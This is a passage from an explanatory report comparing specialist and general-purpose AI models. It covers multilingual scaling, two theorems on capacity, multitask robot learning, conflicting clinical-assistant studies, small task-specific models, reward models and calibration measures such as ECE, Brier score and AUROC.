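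If total data is also fixed, each language gets a quarter as much, and training on several languages looks considerably worse. Longpre and colleagues also measured this case and found that loss rose steadily as they added languages, though less in larger models. Some of this rise comes from the model seeing less of each language rather than from interference.

A model need not get worse as it learns more languages if it can grow. Covering four times as many languages at the same loss takes 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much data in total, which is about 32% less data per language (2.74 / 4 ≈ 0.68). Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so it rises by a factor of about 3.8.

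Four separate single-language models would take four times the computation of one, so by this law a joint model saves only about 4%. The larger savings are in text, which matters for languages that have little of it, and in storage, because the joint model is 1.4 times the size of a single-language model and replaces four of them. But a user who needs only one language has to run the larger model, which takes more computation for the same average loss.

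A developer who wants a model for one language could also fine-tune a multilingual model. In tests with 2-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning gave better results at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Few languages have that much text, so fine-tuning a multilingual model will often be the better choice.

The loss of capacity may not be inherent in having many languages. Bafna and colleagues prove that a model could represent meanings in L languages using extra dimensions whose number grows only as log L. Their construction represents each word with two lists of numbers joined together, one for its meaning and one for its language. The number of languages that a model can tell apart grows exponentially with the length of the language list, so 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. They conclude that the loss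 observed in practice comes from data and training conditions.

The proof behind this conclusion assumes that all languages share one set of concepts, and it doesn't cover the vocabulary and grammar that a model also has to store. It shows that a good arrangement exists, but not that training would find it. The fitted exponent of 0.11 describes models that were actually trained, so it doesn't contradict the proof. Neither result can safely be extended to tasks such as chess and tax law, which have much less in common than two languages do.

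### Two theorems about specialists and generalists

Two theoretical results from 2026 appear to disagree about whether specialists can beat generalists because they make different assumptions. Stiles and Wornell (2026) prove that a specialist can win when capacity is scarce, while the *Task Ecologies* theorem shows that no specialist can beat a generalist with zero excess loss.

In Stiles and Wornell's model, an input consists of d independent features, each normally distributed with variance 1. A system may keep only R bits of information about each input. A specialist divides these bits equally among k of the features, while a generalist divides them equally among all d. Keeping r bits about a feature reduces the uncertainty about it, measured as variance, from 1 to 2^(−2r).

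They then evaluate both systems on tasks for which the specialist's features are more relevant than the average feature, but which also need something the specialist leaves out. The specialist does better on these tasks when R is small enough, and the generalist does better when R is large enough.

One of their illustrations has 16 features. The specialist keeps four, which cover 60% of what the tasks depend on. The remaining uncertainty is 0.4 + 0.6 × 2^(−R/2) for the specialist and 2^(−R/8) for the generalist.

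| Bits kept per input | Specialist's remaining uncertainty | Generalist's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The specialist learns quickly about its four features but can never get below 0.40, because it ignores the other 40% of what matters. Stiles and Wornell found similar crossovers when they compressed the features of real photographs of faces.

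The generalist overtakes the specialist only because the specialist's features miss some of what the tasks depend on. If they covered everything, the specialist's remaining uncertainty would be 2^(−R/2), which is lower than the generalist's at every budget, though the gap could narrow as R grew. This case is probably more relevant to a buyer whose task is fixed and well understood. A buyer who is unsure what the task will involve has more reason to prefer the generalist.

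The theorem in *Task Ecologies* assumes a finite number of possible situations, a model whose parameters stay fixed across tasks, and the best possible use of whatever the model represents. Under these assumptions, excess loss arises only if the model treats two situations alike when some of its training text would distinguish them. A generalist with zero excess loss keeps every distinction that any of its tasks needs, so a specialist could not do better on any of those tasks.

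A generalist needs enough capacity to achieve zero excess loss. If the tasks together require distinguishing eight equally likely situations, its representation must carry three bits. A specialist whose task only divides the eight into two equal groups needs one bit. A generalist with three bits can match every specialist, but one limited to a single bit has to merge situations that some task distinguishes, and the specialist may then outperform it.

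The results are therefore compatible, because *Task Ecologies* describes a generalist with enough capacity, while Stiles and Wornell describe one whose capacity is scarce. In their model, too, the generalist's remaining uncertainty approaches zero as the budget grows.

It is difficult to say where a real model falls between these cases. Stiles and Wornell's budget is the information kept about each input, not the number of parameters. *Task Ecologies* separates what a model represents from how well the model uses it, and a real model may represent a distinction but fail to act on it. The paper also says that its result is not a claim about calibration.

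### Many robot tasks in one model

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, was long one of the clearest examples of interference. Developers often trained one agent per task because joint training was unstable. But Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) found in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* that joint models matched or beat single-task specialists.

Their experiments covered 283 simulated tasks, including walking with a humanoid robot, handling objects and playing Atari games. They trained a joint model on each group of tasks, such as 50 tasks for one robot arm. Simply giving an existing method several tasks at once made its overall performance worse, so they changed it in three ways:

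- They used a much larger and more stable network to predict future rewards.
- They changed the loss function so that tasks with large rewards no longer dominated training.
- They gave the network a learned description of each task, which let it treat similar tasks alike.

The larger network accounted for about 60% of the improvement. Gradient conflicts also became less frequent as the number of parameters grew, which makes the two explanations for interference, limited capacity and gradient conflict, hard to separate.

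The joint model saw more data in total than any specialist, but had the same amount of experience on each task. To measure the effect of breadth directly, Nauman and colleagues trained models on three, six or nine humanoid tasks and tested all of them on the same three. Performance on those three improved with the number of training tasks, most clearly in the largest models.

The result depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. The nine tasks all used similar humanoid bodies, so much of what the models learned for one task could be used for others. The models also learned by acting and observing what happened. When Nauman and colleagues trained on a fixed set of recorded data instead, their method did slightly worse than an existing one. Still, the result shows that learning many tasks did not make interference inevitable in earlier joint models.

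### Average performance and large errors

Nearly all of this evidence is about average loss or accuracy. Longpre and colleagues measured average loss on text, and Nauman and colleagues averaged scores over tasks. Neither result shows whether a broad model gives the same answer when a user rewords a question, or how bad its worst mistakes are. If a model with limited capacity loses rare distinctions first, a general model's extra failures may occur mostly on unusual inputs, where they would hardly change the average.

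Kang's alloy study is a partial exception. Joint training made average performance on hardness worse and produced more large errors. In another test, Kang gave each task its own copy of the shared layers and trained the copies to stay similar. The largest error on hardness fell from 3.11 to 1.95, but R² rose only from 0.735 to 0.764 and the 95th-percentile error rose slightly. The same change can therefore affect the worst error and the typical error differently. However, the test set had only 120 alloys with known hardness, and the largest error in each case comes from a single alloy.

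## Specialist and general systems compared on the same narrow tasks

A broad model can do worse at a task because of interference or better because of transfer. Comparisons between finished systems show which effect a buyer is likely to notice, but differences in size, age and design can also affect the results greatly. In medicine, two studies from June 2026 tested some of the same products on doctors' questions and reached opposite conclusions.

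### Two studies of clinical assistants

OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI are commercial tools that answer clinical questions for doctors. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues compared them with general models in a 2025 preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. For the final version, which *Nature Medicine* published in June 2026, they switched to newer general models and added a test graded by physicians. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the published scores for MedQA and HealthBench. The scores for real queries are in the journal's *Peer Review File*.

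| System | MedQA, 500 questions (% correct) | HealthBench, 500 items (out of 100) | Real queries, 100 (scale of 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

MedQA's questions resemble those on the US medical licensing exam. OpenAI's HealthBench scores free-text answers against criteria based on physicians' judgments. The real queries came from clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, who had entered them into the hospital's own GPT-based chatbot. Twelve physicians rated the answers, three per answer, without knowing which system had produced them.

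The general models led on all three tests, though Claude got only three more exam questions right than OpenEvidence. On the real queries, all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools, which did about as well as the free AI summaries in Google Search (3.27).

The physicians also marked answers that were harmful or contained hallucinations, and found no significant difference between the systems. OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, scoring 2.84 out of 4, and Vishwanath and colleagues concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models, though in medicine an unhelpful refusal may be better than a wrong answer.

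Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence. Physicians in 36 US states, 149 in all, graded answers to questions from their own specialty. Each grader saw two unlabeled answers side by side and chose the better one on accuracy and four other criteria, or called them about equal.

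The main result is a win difference:

D = (wins − losses) / comparisons

A system's win difference is +100 points if graders always prefer it and zero if it wins as often as it loses. OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was +24.7 points, compared with −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, quality of sources and ease of checking.

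OpenEvidence's win difference of 24.7 points doesn't mean it was right 24.7 points more often. In comparisons with GPT-5.5, the physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7%, and saw little difference in the other 40%. A win may also reflect only a small flaw in the losing answer. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that graders called "much better", OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy fell to +9.6, and Claude's was +2.8.

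### Why the two studies disagree

In each study, the questions had originally been written for the kind of system that won. Doctors may well ask specialist and general tools different things. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at a medical research center, says he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses but takes tricky cases to a general model. If many doctors do the same, the questions written for each kind of tool would include more of what that tool does well.

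The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because the studies' results also conflict on HealthBench. Vishwanath and colleagues found OpenEvidence 25 points behind GPT-5.2, but when Feng and colleagues gave their physicians answers to 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence had a win difference of +14.1 points for accuracy. The studies used different samples of questions, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse the order.

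Differences in grading are a more likely cause. For HealthBench, Vishwanath and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Gemini and Claude score the answers against fixed criteria, so the general models were judging themselves and their rivals. Feng and colleagues asked physicians to compare whole answers. When they had the general models repeat these comparisons, the models mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best, although GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. The fixed criteria may therefore have mattered more than the use of machine judges.

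Vishwanath and colleagues had only 12 physicians and, as far as Feng and colleagues could tell, did not match them to questions by specialty. Feng and colleagues had many more, but only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians invited took part, and they may not be typical. Graders in both studies often disagreed about individual answers. On scales where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.10 to 0.20 in the first study and 0.23 to 0.38 on most criteria in the second.

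Differences between versions of the general models probably explain little, since Feng and colleagues used the same models or newer ones. OpenEvidence may have improved between February, when Vishwanath and colleagues last tested it, and June, but it has no public version numbers, so outsiders can't check.

The researchers also used OpenEvidence in different ways. Vishwanath and colleagues typed questions into its website because they had no access to a programming interface. Feng and colleagues used one to avoid the formatting problems and cut-off text that can come from copying web pages. This difference could explain some of OpenEvidence's poor clarity score in the first study, but nobody has tested that.

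Referees of the first study worried about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so contamination could have inflated the general models' scores on them. But the hospital's queries were private, and the general models led on those too. Contamination may therefore have widened the gap on the public tests without causing the general models' overall lead.

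Writing style could have raised the ratings of either the general or the specialist systems. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, told Spichak that physicians' overall ratings probably favor general models because they are more fluent and conversational. In the second study, graders tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. Length may explain why GPT-5.5 came last, but it doesn't explain why OpenEvidence came first, because OpenEvidence's win difference for accuracy was still +17.2 points when its answer was the shorter one.

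OpenEvidence's involvement is the main reason for caution about the second study. The company helped plan the data collection, emailed the physicians and paid those who took part. However, none of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, the statistician analyzed the results without knowing which system was which, and the questions, answers and ratings are public. Familiarity with the product may have helped OpenEvidence. It clearly led both among physicians with an OpenEvidence account and among those without one, but its win difference for accuracy was larger among account holders (+33.8 points versus +22.6).

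According to Spichak, OpenEvidence also demanded a retraction of the first study and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, because the researchers had earlier asked for access to its system for an in-house medical AI. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stand by their results and had disclosed their relevant interests.

The second study has the better panel of graders, but the first is more independent of the companies it tested, so it is hard to prefer either. Together they suggest that the best general and clinical systems of mid-2026 performed similarly enough for the choice of questions and grading method to determine which scored higher.

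Neither study can show whether broad training makes a model less reliable. A referee pointed out that both clinical tools are built on large language models, and TechTarget reports that their underlying models and training are not public. A clinical tool could do better because it searches the medical literature, has special instructions or uses a layout that suits doctors, and it could do worse because its underlying model is older or smaller.

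### General and medical language models

Comparing models rather than products isolates the effect of training somewhat better. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 language models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, where patients or doctors had asked a question and a verified physician had replied. A language model turned each physician's advice into a list of criteria. The tested models earned points for meeting the criteria and lost points for errors such as recommending antibiotics for a virus.

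The general model GPT-5.2 came first with 39.2%. The best medical model, Baichuan-M3, scored 25.6%, and Google's medical model, MedGemma 27B, scored 5.9%. Baichuan-M3 beat several strong general models, including Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%, so the scores don't fully support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that general models consistently beat medical ones. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the answers, which may have helped the GPT models at the top.

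Differences in size also complicate the comparison, as Yan and colleagues suggest. The leading general models are probably much larger than most of the medical ones, and MedGemma 27B did about as well as the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.4%). *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reports similarly mixed results. MedGemma-27B often came second, but the other medical models did no better than several general ones. The paper warns that this isn't evidence that medical fine-tuning fails, because the models also differed in design, amount of training and overall ability.

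On LiveMedBench, 32 of the 38 models scored lower on cases published after their training data ended. Yan and colleagues also tested six models on cases from January 2026. Baichuan-M3, a medical model, lost the least, falling from 25.6% to 24.5%. GPT-5.2 fell from 39.2% to 36.8%, and Qwen3-14B, a small general model, fell from 15.5% to 8.7%. Giving Qwen3-14B access to medical references brought it back to 15.5%, so much of its loss seems to have come from missing knowledge. The six included only one medical model, so this is only weak evidence that specialists hold up better on new cases.

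The ranking also depends on which errors count. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly higher overall than GPT-OSS 120B, a general model that scored 25.0%, but it failed 48.4% of the safety criteria, compared with 45.0% for GPT-OSS. A hospital most concerned about dangerous advice might therefore prefer GPT-OSS.

How medical models compare with general ones depends heavily on the kind of answer required. In *PsychiatryBench*, the medical model MedGemma averaged 78.5% across psychiatric tasks, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. MedGemma outperformed nearly every general model at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on writing management plans and 87.7% on answering linked series of questions, while the top general models reached about 96% on such open-ended tasks.

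*An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, Google's own evaluation of its specialist model MedGemma, found that the model outperformed much larger general models on medical image tasks. The smallest version, with 4 billion parameters, cost 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in the comparison. General models were probably trained on far fewer labeled X-rays than medical exam questions, so a specialist can gain more from extra training on X-rays.

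### Small specialists on fixed-format tasks

Chess is the clearest case of a narrow system outperforming a general one. In *When Smaller Models Win*, an article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, Rosenblat (2026) gives two reasons: most of a language model's parameters and training serve abilities that are useless in chess, and the chess engine Stockfish also uses a search algorithm that works through possible sequences of moves. Only the first reason concerns generality. An engine would keep the advantage of its search even over a language model trained only on chess, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how much generality reduces performance.

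Hurricane forecasting is even harder to use as evidence. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, described in *Nature* in August 2026, competes with other forecasting systems, none of which is a general language model. Outperforming them would be evidence about forecasting methods rather than generality.

Some office tasks allow a more direct comparison. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* describes a system that sorts patients' online requests into a hospital's own categories, such as prescription refills. The specialist was MacBERT, a language model with only 0.1 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on the hospital's data. It beat two models many times larger, the general model Qwen2.5-7B and the medical model HuatuoGPT-II.

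The larger models had no training on the hospital's data, which the researchers acknowledge made the comparison uneven. HuatuoGPT-II's defeat is still informative, because its medical specialization covered drugs and diseases, while the task was to follow one hospital's administrative rules.

A similar result comes from "typed decisions", in which a model reads a document and chooses from a fixed set of options, such as whether to pay an invoice or hold it. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) tested a 421-million-parameter specialist on 2,000 such decisions about invoices, customer service, security alerts and the records of AI agents. The specialist chose the expected answer 76.7% of the time. The starting model, which had no training on these four kinds of work, scored 36.3%, below the 48.4% from always picking the most common answer to each question.

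The expected answers came from another language model, roughly as capable as one with 4 billion parameters, so they are not necessarily correct. When asked again, that model gave the same answer only 73.5% of the time. The specialist scored higher than this, possibly in part because it learned the other model's habits. The dataset's publisher also lists a score of 76.8% for meraGPT Decider 1, a commercial model with no training on these four kinds of work. If that figure is right, narrow training made a small model competitive with broader ones but did not put it ahead of all of them.

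### A claim about stability

In *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates*, Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop compared general models with a small specialist that sorts financial regulations by topic. They found that leading general models gave different answers to identical questions up to 100 times as often as the specialist. The specialist was also 16 points ahead of the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on documents about money laundering, and 21 points ahead of general models on documents about cryptocurrency.

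The figures need some care because they come from Regulatory Genome, the project that built the specialist. "Up to 100 times" is the most extreme case, not an average. The ratio can be large even if the general models' answers rarely change, because the specialist's almost never do.

The specialist's consistency may have little to do with narrow training. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop describe its outputs as deterministic, meaning the same input always produces the same output. A developer can get close to this with many general models by setting the temperature to zero, provided the hardware and software don't introduce small variations. A fairer test would run both models under the same settings and also reword the questions.

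Stable answers can still be wrong. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop describe the 16-point lead as a relative gain of 38%, which implies scores of about 42 for Gemini and 58 for the specialist. For cryptocurrency, the implied scores are about 29 and 50. The specialist does better on both, but it makes many mistakes and, like the steady model described earlier, repeats them.

### A matched comparison of reward models

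In all of the comparisons so far, the specialist and the general system differ in data, design or size. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) avoids most of these problems. A reward model judges which of two answers to a request is better, and developers use such judgments to train chatbots. Pan fine-tuned separate copies of ModernBERT, a small pre-trained language model, to judge conversation, reasoning (math and code) and safety (whether a chatbot should refuse a request). Pan then trained one "all-at-once" model of the same size on the data for all three.

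| Model | Parameters | Chat | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, one per task | 400 million each | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| One all-at-once model | 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% |
| Three smaller specialists | 150 million each | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM | 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not public | 93.0% | 84.7% | 81.6% |

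In the notation used earlier, C_t is 7.8 points for chat, 14.5 for reasoning and 10.1 for safety. These are large drops, and they come from combining only three related tasks. Even the 150-million-parameter specialists beat the larger all-at-once model on two of the three tasks. Pan also merged the specialists by averaging their parameters, but the merged model did not do well on all three tasks either.

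The specialists and the all-at-once model aren't perfectly matched. The best reasoning specialist used a training method that changes the model in a more restricted way, and Pan searched for good settings separately for each model. If the search was less successful for the all-at-once model, the comparison would understate how well that model can perform. The three specialists together also have three times as many parameters. Every model began with the same general pre-training, so the result applies only to breadth in the last stage of training.

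Models this small may lack the capacity for all three tasks, but Pan did not measure conflicts between the tasks' gradients, so the cause remains open. Results for the much larger models in the table suggest that scale can make up for breadth. Llama3-SteerLM-RM, which handles all three tasks, beat the specialists clearly on chat and narrowly on safety, and was almost level with them on reasoning. It was also at a disadvantage because the official test has a reward model score each answer separately, while Pan's models saw both answers at once.

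Someone who can run only a 400-million-parameter model should therefore train one per task, but someone who can run a 70-billion-parameter model may not need specialists. Pan was interested in the first case, because some applications call a reward model so often that a large one becomes too expensive.

### Capable models and simple rules

People sometimes cite the failures of very capable models as evidence for specialists, even when no specialist was tested. The World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026) describes a test at a company that processes over $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. The article's writer, Rui Yang Teo, and a co-author at MIT built a system of AI agents to investigate invoice errors and ran it on the same 44 invoices with different combinations of models.

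The most expensive combination of models resolved 91% of the invoices without human help, a budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved all of them. Every failure occurred in spotting duplicate invoices, which required applying five competing rules at once. Teo writes that the most capable model gave hedged answers on borderline matches, while a more constrained model flagged them.

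The three combinations failed on four, two and zero invoices, which is very little evidence for comparing them. Even if the most expensive and the mid-priced combination were equally good, four invoices on which they differed would all favor the same one by chance one time in eight. Teo acknowledges that the sample is small and doesn't present the results as a final ranking.

The test also compares models by price rather than breadth. The cheaper models were also general language models, as far as the article indicates, and they were used with the same agents and instructions. If the effect is real, it suggests that longer reasoning can hurt performance on simple rules. A developer might fix that without a specialist model, by telling the expensive model to reason less or by writing the duplicate check as ordinary software.

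When Teo kept the expensive reasoning model but switched to a cheaper one for reading the documents, computation per invoice rose by about 68%, because the reasoning model had to clean up messier text first. A specialist that performs well alone could cause the same problem in a system built from several models if its output doesn't suit the next component.

### What the specialists' wins have in common

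Most of the tasks on which narrow models did better have a fixed input format, plenty of examples of exactly the same task, and scoring that requires little judgment. Chess has all three, and sorting requests into a hospital's categories roughly does too. When a model has to combine facts about a patient into a plan, developers can't easily collect examples that cover every situation, and the broader model's knowledge becomes more useful.

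MedQA is an exception to this pattern. It also has a fixed format and a clear score, but general models did better on it. This may be because textbooks and exam questions are widely available online, unlike a hospital's sorting rules, so general models have already learned much of what a specialist medical model would. The Regulatory Genome results fit this explanation, because the specialist's lead was larger for cryptocurrency, a newer area of regulation that general models have probably seen less text about.

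If so, many specialists win because they have information the general models lack. A developer could test this by putting the hospital's rules and a few hundred sorted requests into a general model's prompt. The gap might shrink considerably, as it did when better prompting alone nearly halved GPT-4's errors on medical exam questions. The hospital and typed-decision studies gave the untrained models no worked examples, so they show the value of the specialist's data more than any harm from breadth. Pan's experiment is stronger evidence of harm because the all-at-once model also had the specialists' data.

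OpenEvidence's win in the second medical study is the main exception, because doctors' questions are varied and the answers are free text. Its largest advantage was in source quality (+38.8 points), which suggests that the literature search and the product's design were responsible. A company could add both to a general model without narrowing the model's training.

Few of these studies measured reliability beyond average quality. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop compared repeated answers, and Nandakishore found that the specialist's stated confidence was too low for its results. Vishwanath and colleagues looked for harmful answers. Feng, Yan and Pan and their colleagues based their main results on one answer per question or judgment, which can't reveal inconsistency.

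The search for harmful answers was also too small to support firm conclusions. A clinical assistant that gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 answers, on average, would have about a 61% chance of giving none in a test of 100 queries (0.995^100 ≈ 0.61). In that case, the test could not distinguish it from an assistant that never gives dangerous advice.

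## Calibration in general and specialized models

A well-calibrated system is right on about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. An operator can tolerate a fair number of errors if the system's confidence shows which answers a person should check. Breadth could therefore make a system less reliable by worsening its calibration, even if its accuracy doesn't fall.

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in several ways. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, the percentage it states when asked, and behavior such as hedging or refusing. Another measure is how far several sampled answers agree. A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another, so calibration figures from different studies are rarely comparable.

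### Calibration error, Brier score and discrimination

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins B_m by confidence and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence p_i and the result y_i, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

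Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score. Suppose a model makes ten predictions, five with 90% confidence and five with 60% confidence. It gets four of the first five right and two of the second five. Accuracy is therefore 80% in the first bin and 40% in the second, which is 10 and 20 points below the model's confidence. Each bin holds half the predictions, so ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The Brier score averages the squared error of each prediction. The four correct answers at 90% contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one 0.81, while the two correct answers at 60% contribute 0.16 each and the three wrong ones 0.36 each. The total is 2.25, and dividing by ten gives 0.225.

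Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Three models that each answer six out of ten questions correctly show that a model can be perfect on either calibration or discrimination and still do badly on the other.

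| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed (the example above) | 90% on five answers, 60% on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| Flat | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Inflated | 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1 |

The flat model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help an operator find errors. The inflated model is badly calibrated, yet an operator who checked every answer below 90% confidence would catch all its mistakes. Rescaling the inflated model's scores would fix its calibration, but no rescaling would help separate the flat model's right answers from its wrong ones.

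A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which training a model only to reduce calibration error brought the error close to zero, but accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing.

### Calibration on average and on one task

A model can be calibrated over all its tasks together but badly calibrated on each of them. Suppose a general model answers every question with 80% confidence. It is right on 53% of tax law questions, which make up a tenth of the total, and on 83% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.1 × 53% + 0.9 × 83% = 80%, so its overall expected calibration error is zero. But for an accountant who uses it only for tax law, the model is overconfident by 27 percentage points.

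The most specific way generality could worsen calibration is by letting easier questions offset a model's overconfidence on harder ones. A model trained only on tax law would have no easier questions to offset its overconfidence.

Theory suggests that calibration should be worst on rare tasks. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why pre-training tends to produce calibrated models. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it puts 70% probability on an answer, lowering that probability would reduce its loss, and training should find this correction if it is easy to learn. To conclude that a model is calibrated on a particular task, they assume that no easy correction remains for that task, which they consider plausible when the task makes up a reasonably large part of the training data. A correction that matters for only one question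 in a thousand lowers the average loss very little, so training could easily miss it.

*Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) provides some evidence of the effect. It tested 12 models on general knowledge and on knowledge tied to a particular language, and calibration was much worse on the language-specific questions. Translating the questions into English improved calibration on both kinds but raised scores only on the general ones. The language-specific questions may simply have been harder, which would make a model look overconfident unless its confidence fell as much as its accuracy.

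Broad training can also improve calibration. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) tested BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models with broad pre-training, on three language tasks. On data unlike their fine-tuning examples, the models' calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of the baselines. Newer general models also became better calibrated in medicine. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an answer to a US medical licensing question about 96% probability, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

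### A medical model that was more overconfident

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model, with UltraMedical, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical text. In one test, the models chose the correct definition of a medical term from five options. In the other, they judged whether a term in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand.

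The general model was slightly more accurate on definitions (76.1% against 74.1%) and clearly more accurate at identifying jargon (58.8% against 53.1%, where guessing would give 50%). It was also better calibrated on both tests. UltraMedical was overconfident mostly on its high-confidence answers, which a clinician would be least likely to check.

The two models made different kinds of errors. The general model was right on 368 jargon questions that UltraMedical got wrong, and in 367 of these UltraMedical had labeled an ordinary term, such as "elevated" or "vaccination", as jargon. UltraMedical was also more confident in its mistakes. On questions that only one model got wrong, the average gap between the scores for the two options was 3.04 when UltraMedical was wrong and 1.64 when the general model was. With two options, these gaps correspond to about 95% and 84% confidence.

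However, the labels in the jargon test are open to question. Every term came from a list that experts had marked as hard for people with little schooling. Keng and Sun then used a program to reclassify terms as ordinary if their medical meaning was close to an everyday one. Some of UltraMedical's "errors" therefore match the experts' original judgment. The definitions test doesn't have this problem, and UltraMedical was overconfident there too.

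It is also hard to tell whether narrowness caused the overconfidence, because the two models share a design and size but differ in training data and procedure. Keng and Sun could not train a controlled version good enough to use. Further training on any subject may distort confidence. Somers and Kim, in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that fine-tuning repeatedly exposes a model to the same facts, which can raise its confidence without making those facts more correct. They propose updating the model only on answers it has not already learned well enough.

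The result does show that a buyer can't assume a specialist's confidence is more trustworthy in its own field.

### Eleven clinical specialties

Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from 11 clinical specialties. The models included two biomedical ones, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. These are their accuracies in four of the specialties, alongside those of general models of the same size:

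| Model | Infectious diseases | Obstetrics and gynecology | Pediatrics | Clinical laboratory science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (general) | 60.1% | 65.1% | 61.6% | 74.2% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 65.9% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (general) | 75.0% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 88.7% |
| Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B | 72.3% | 75.9% | 77.9% | 89.7% |

The smaller biomedical model was usually ahead of its general counterpart. At 70 billion parameters, the general model led in seven of the 11 specialties, and the biomedical model led in the other four by about a point or less. This fits the idea that a larger model can hold medical knowledge alongside everything else. But the biomedical models' names suggest that they were built on Llama 3, which is older than Llama 3.1, and this may be part of the reason the larger one did worse.

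Testoni and Calixto measured confidence mainly by the agreement between ten sampled answers to each question. Neither the biomedical models nor the reasoning models were consistently better on this measure than the general ones. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. In pediatrics, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B was right about 89% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but Llama was better calibrated. On questions about procedures and operations, OpenBioLLM had the highest accuracy of all ten models (71.5%) but the worst calibration and discrimination.

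The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, resembled the inflated model above, with the best discrimination of any model and some of the worst calibration. In obstetrics and gynecology it answered only about half the questions correctly, but it was better than any larger model at assigning lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

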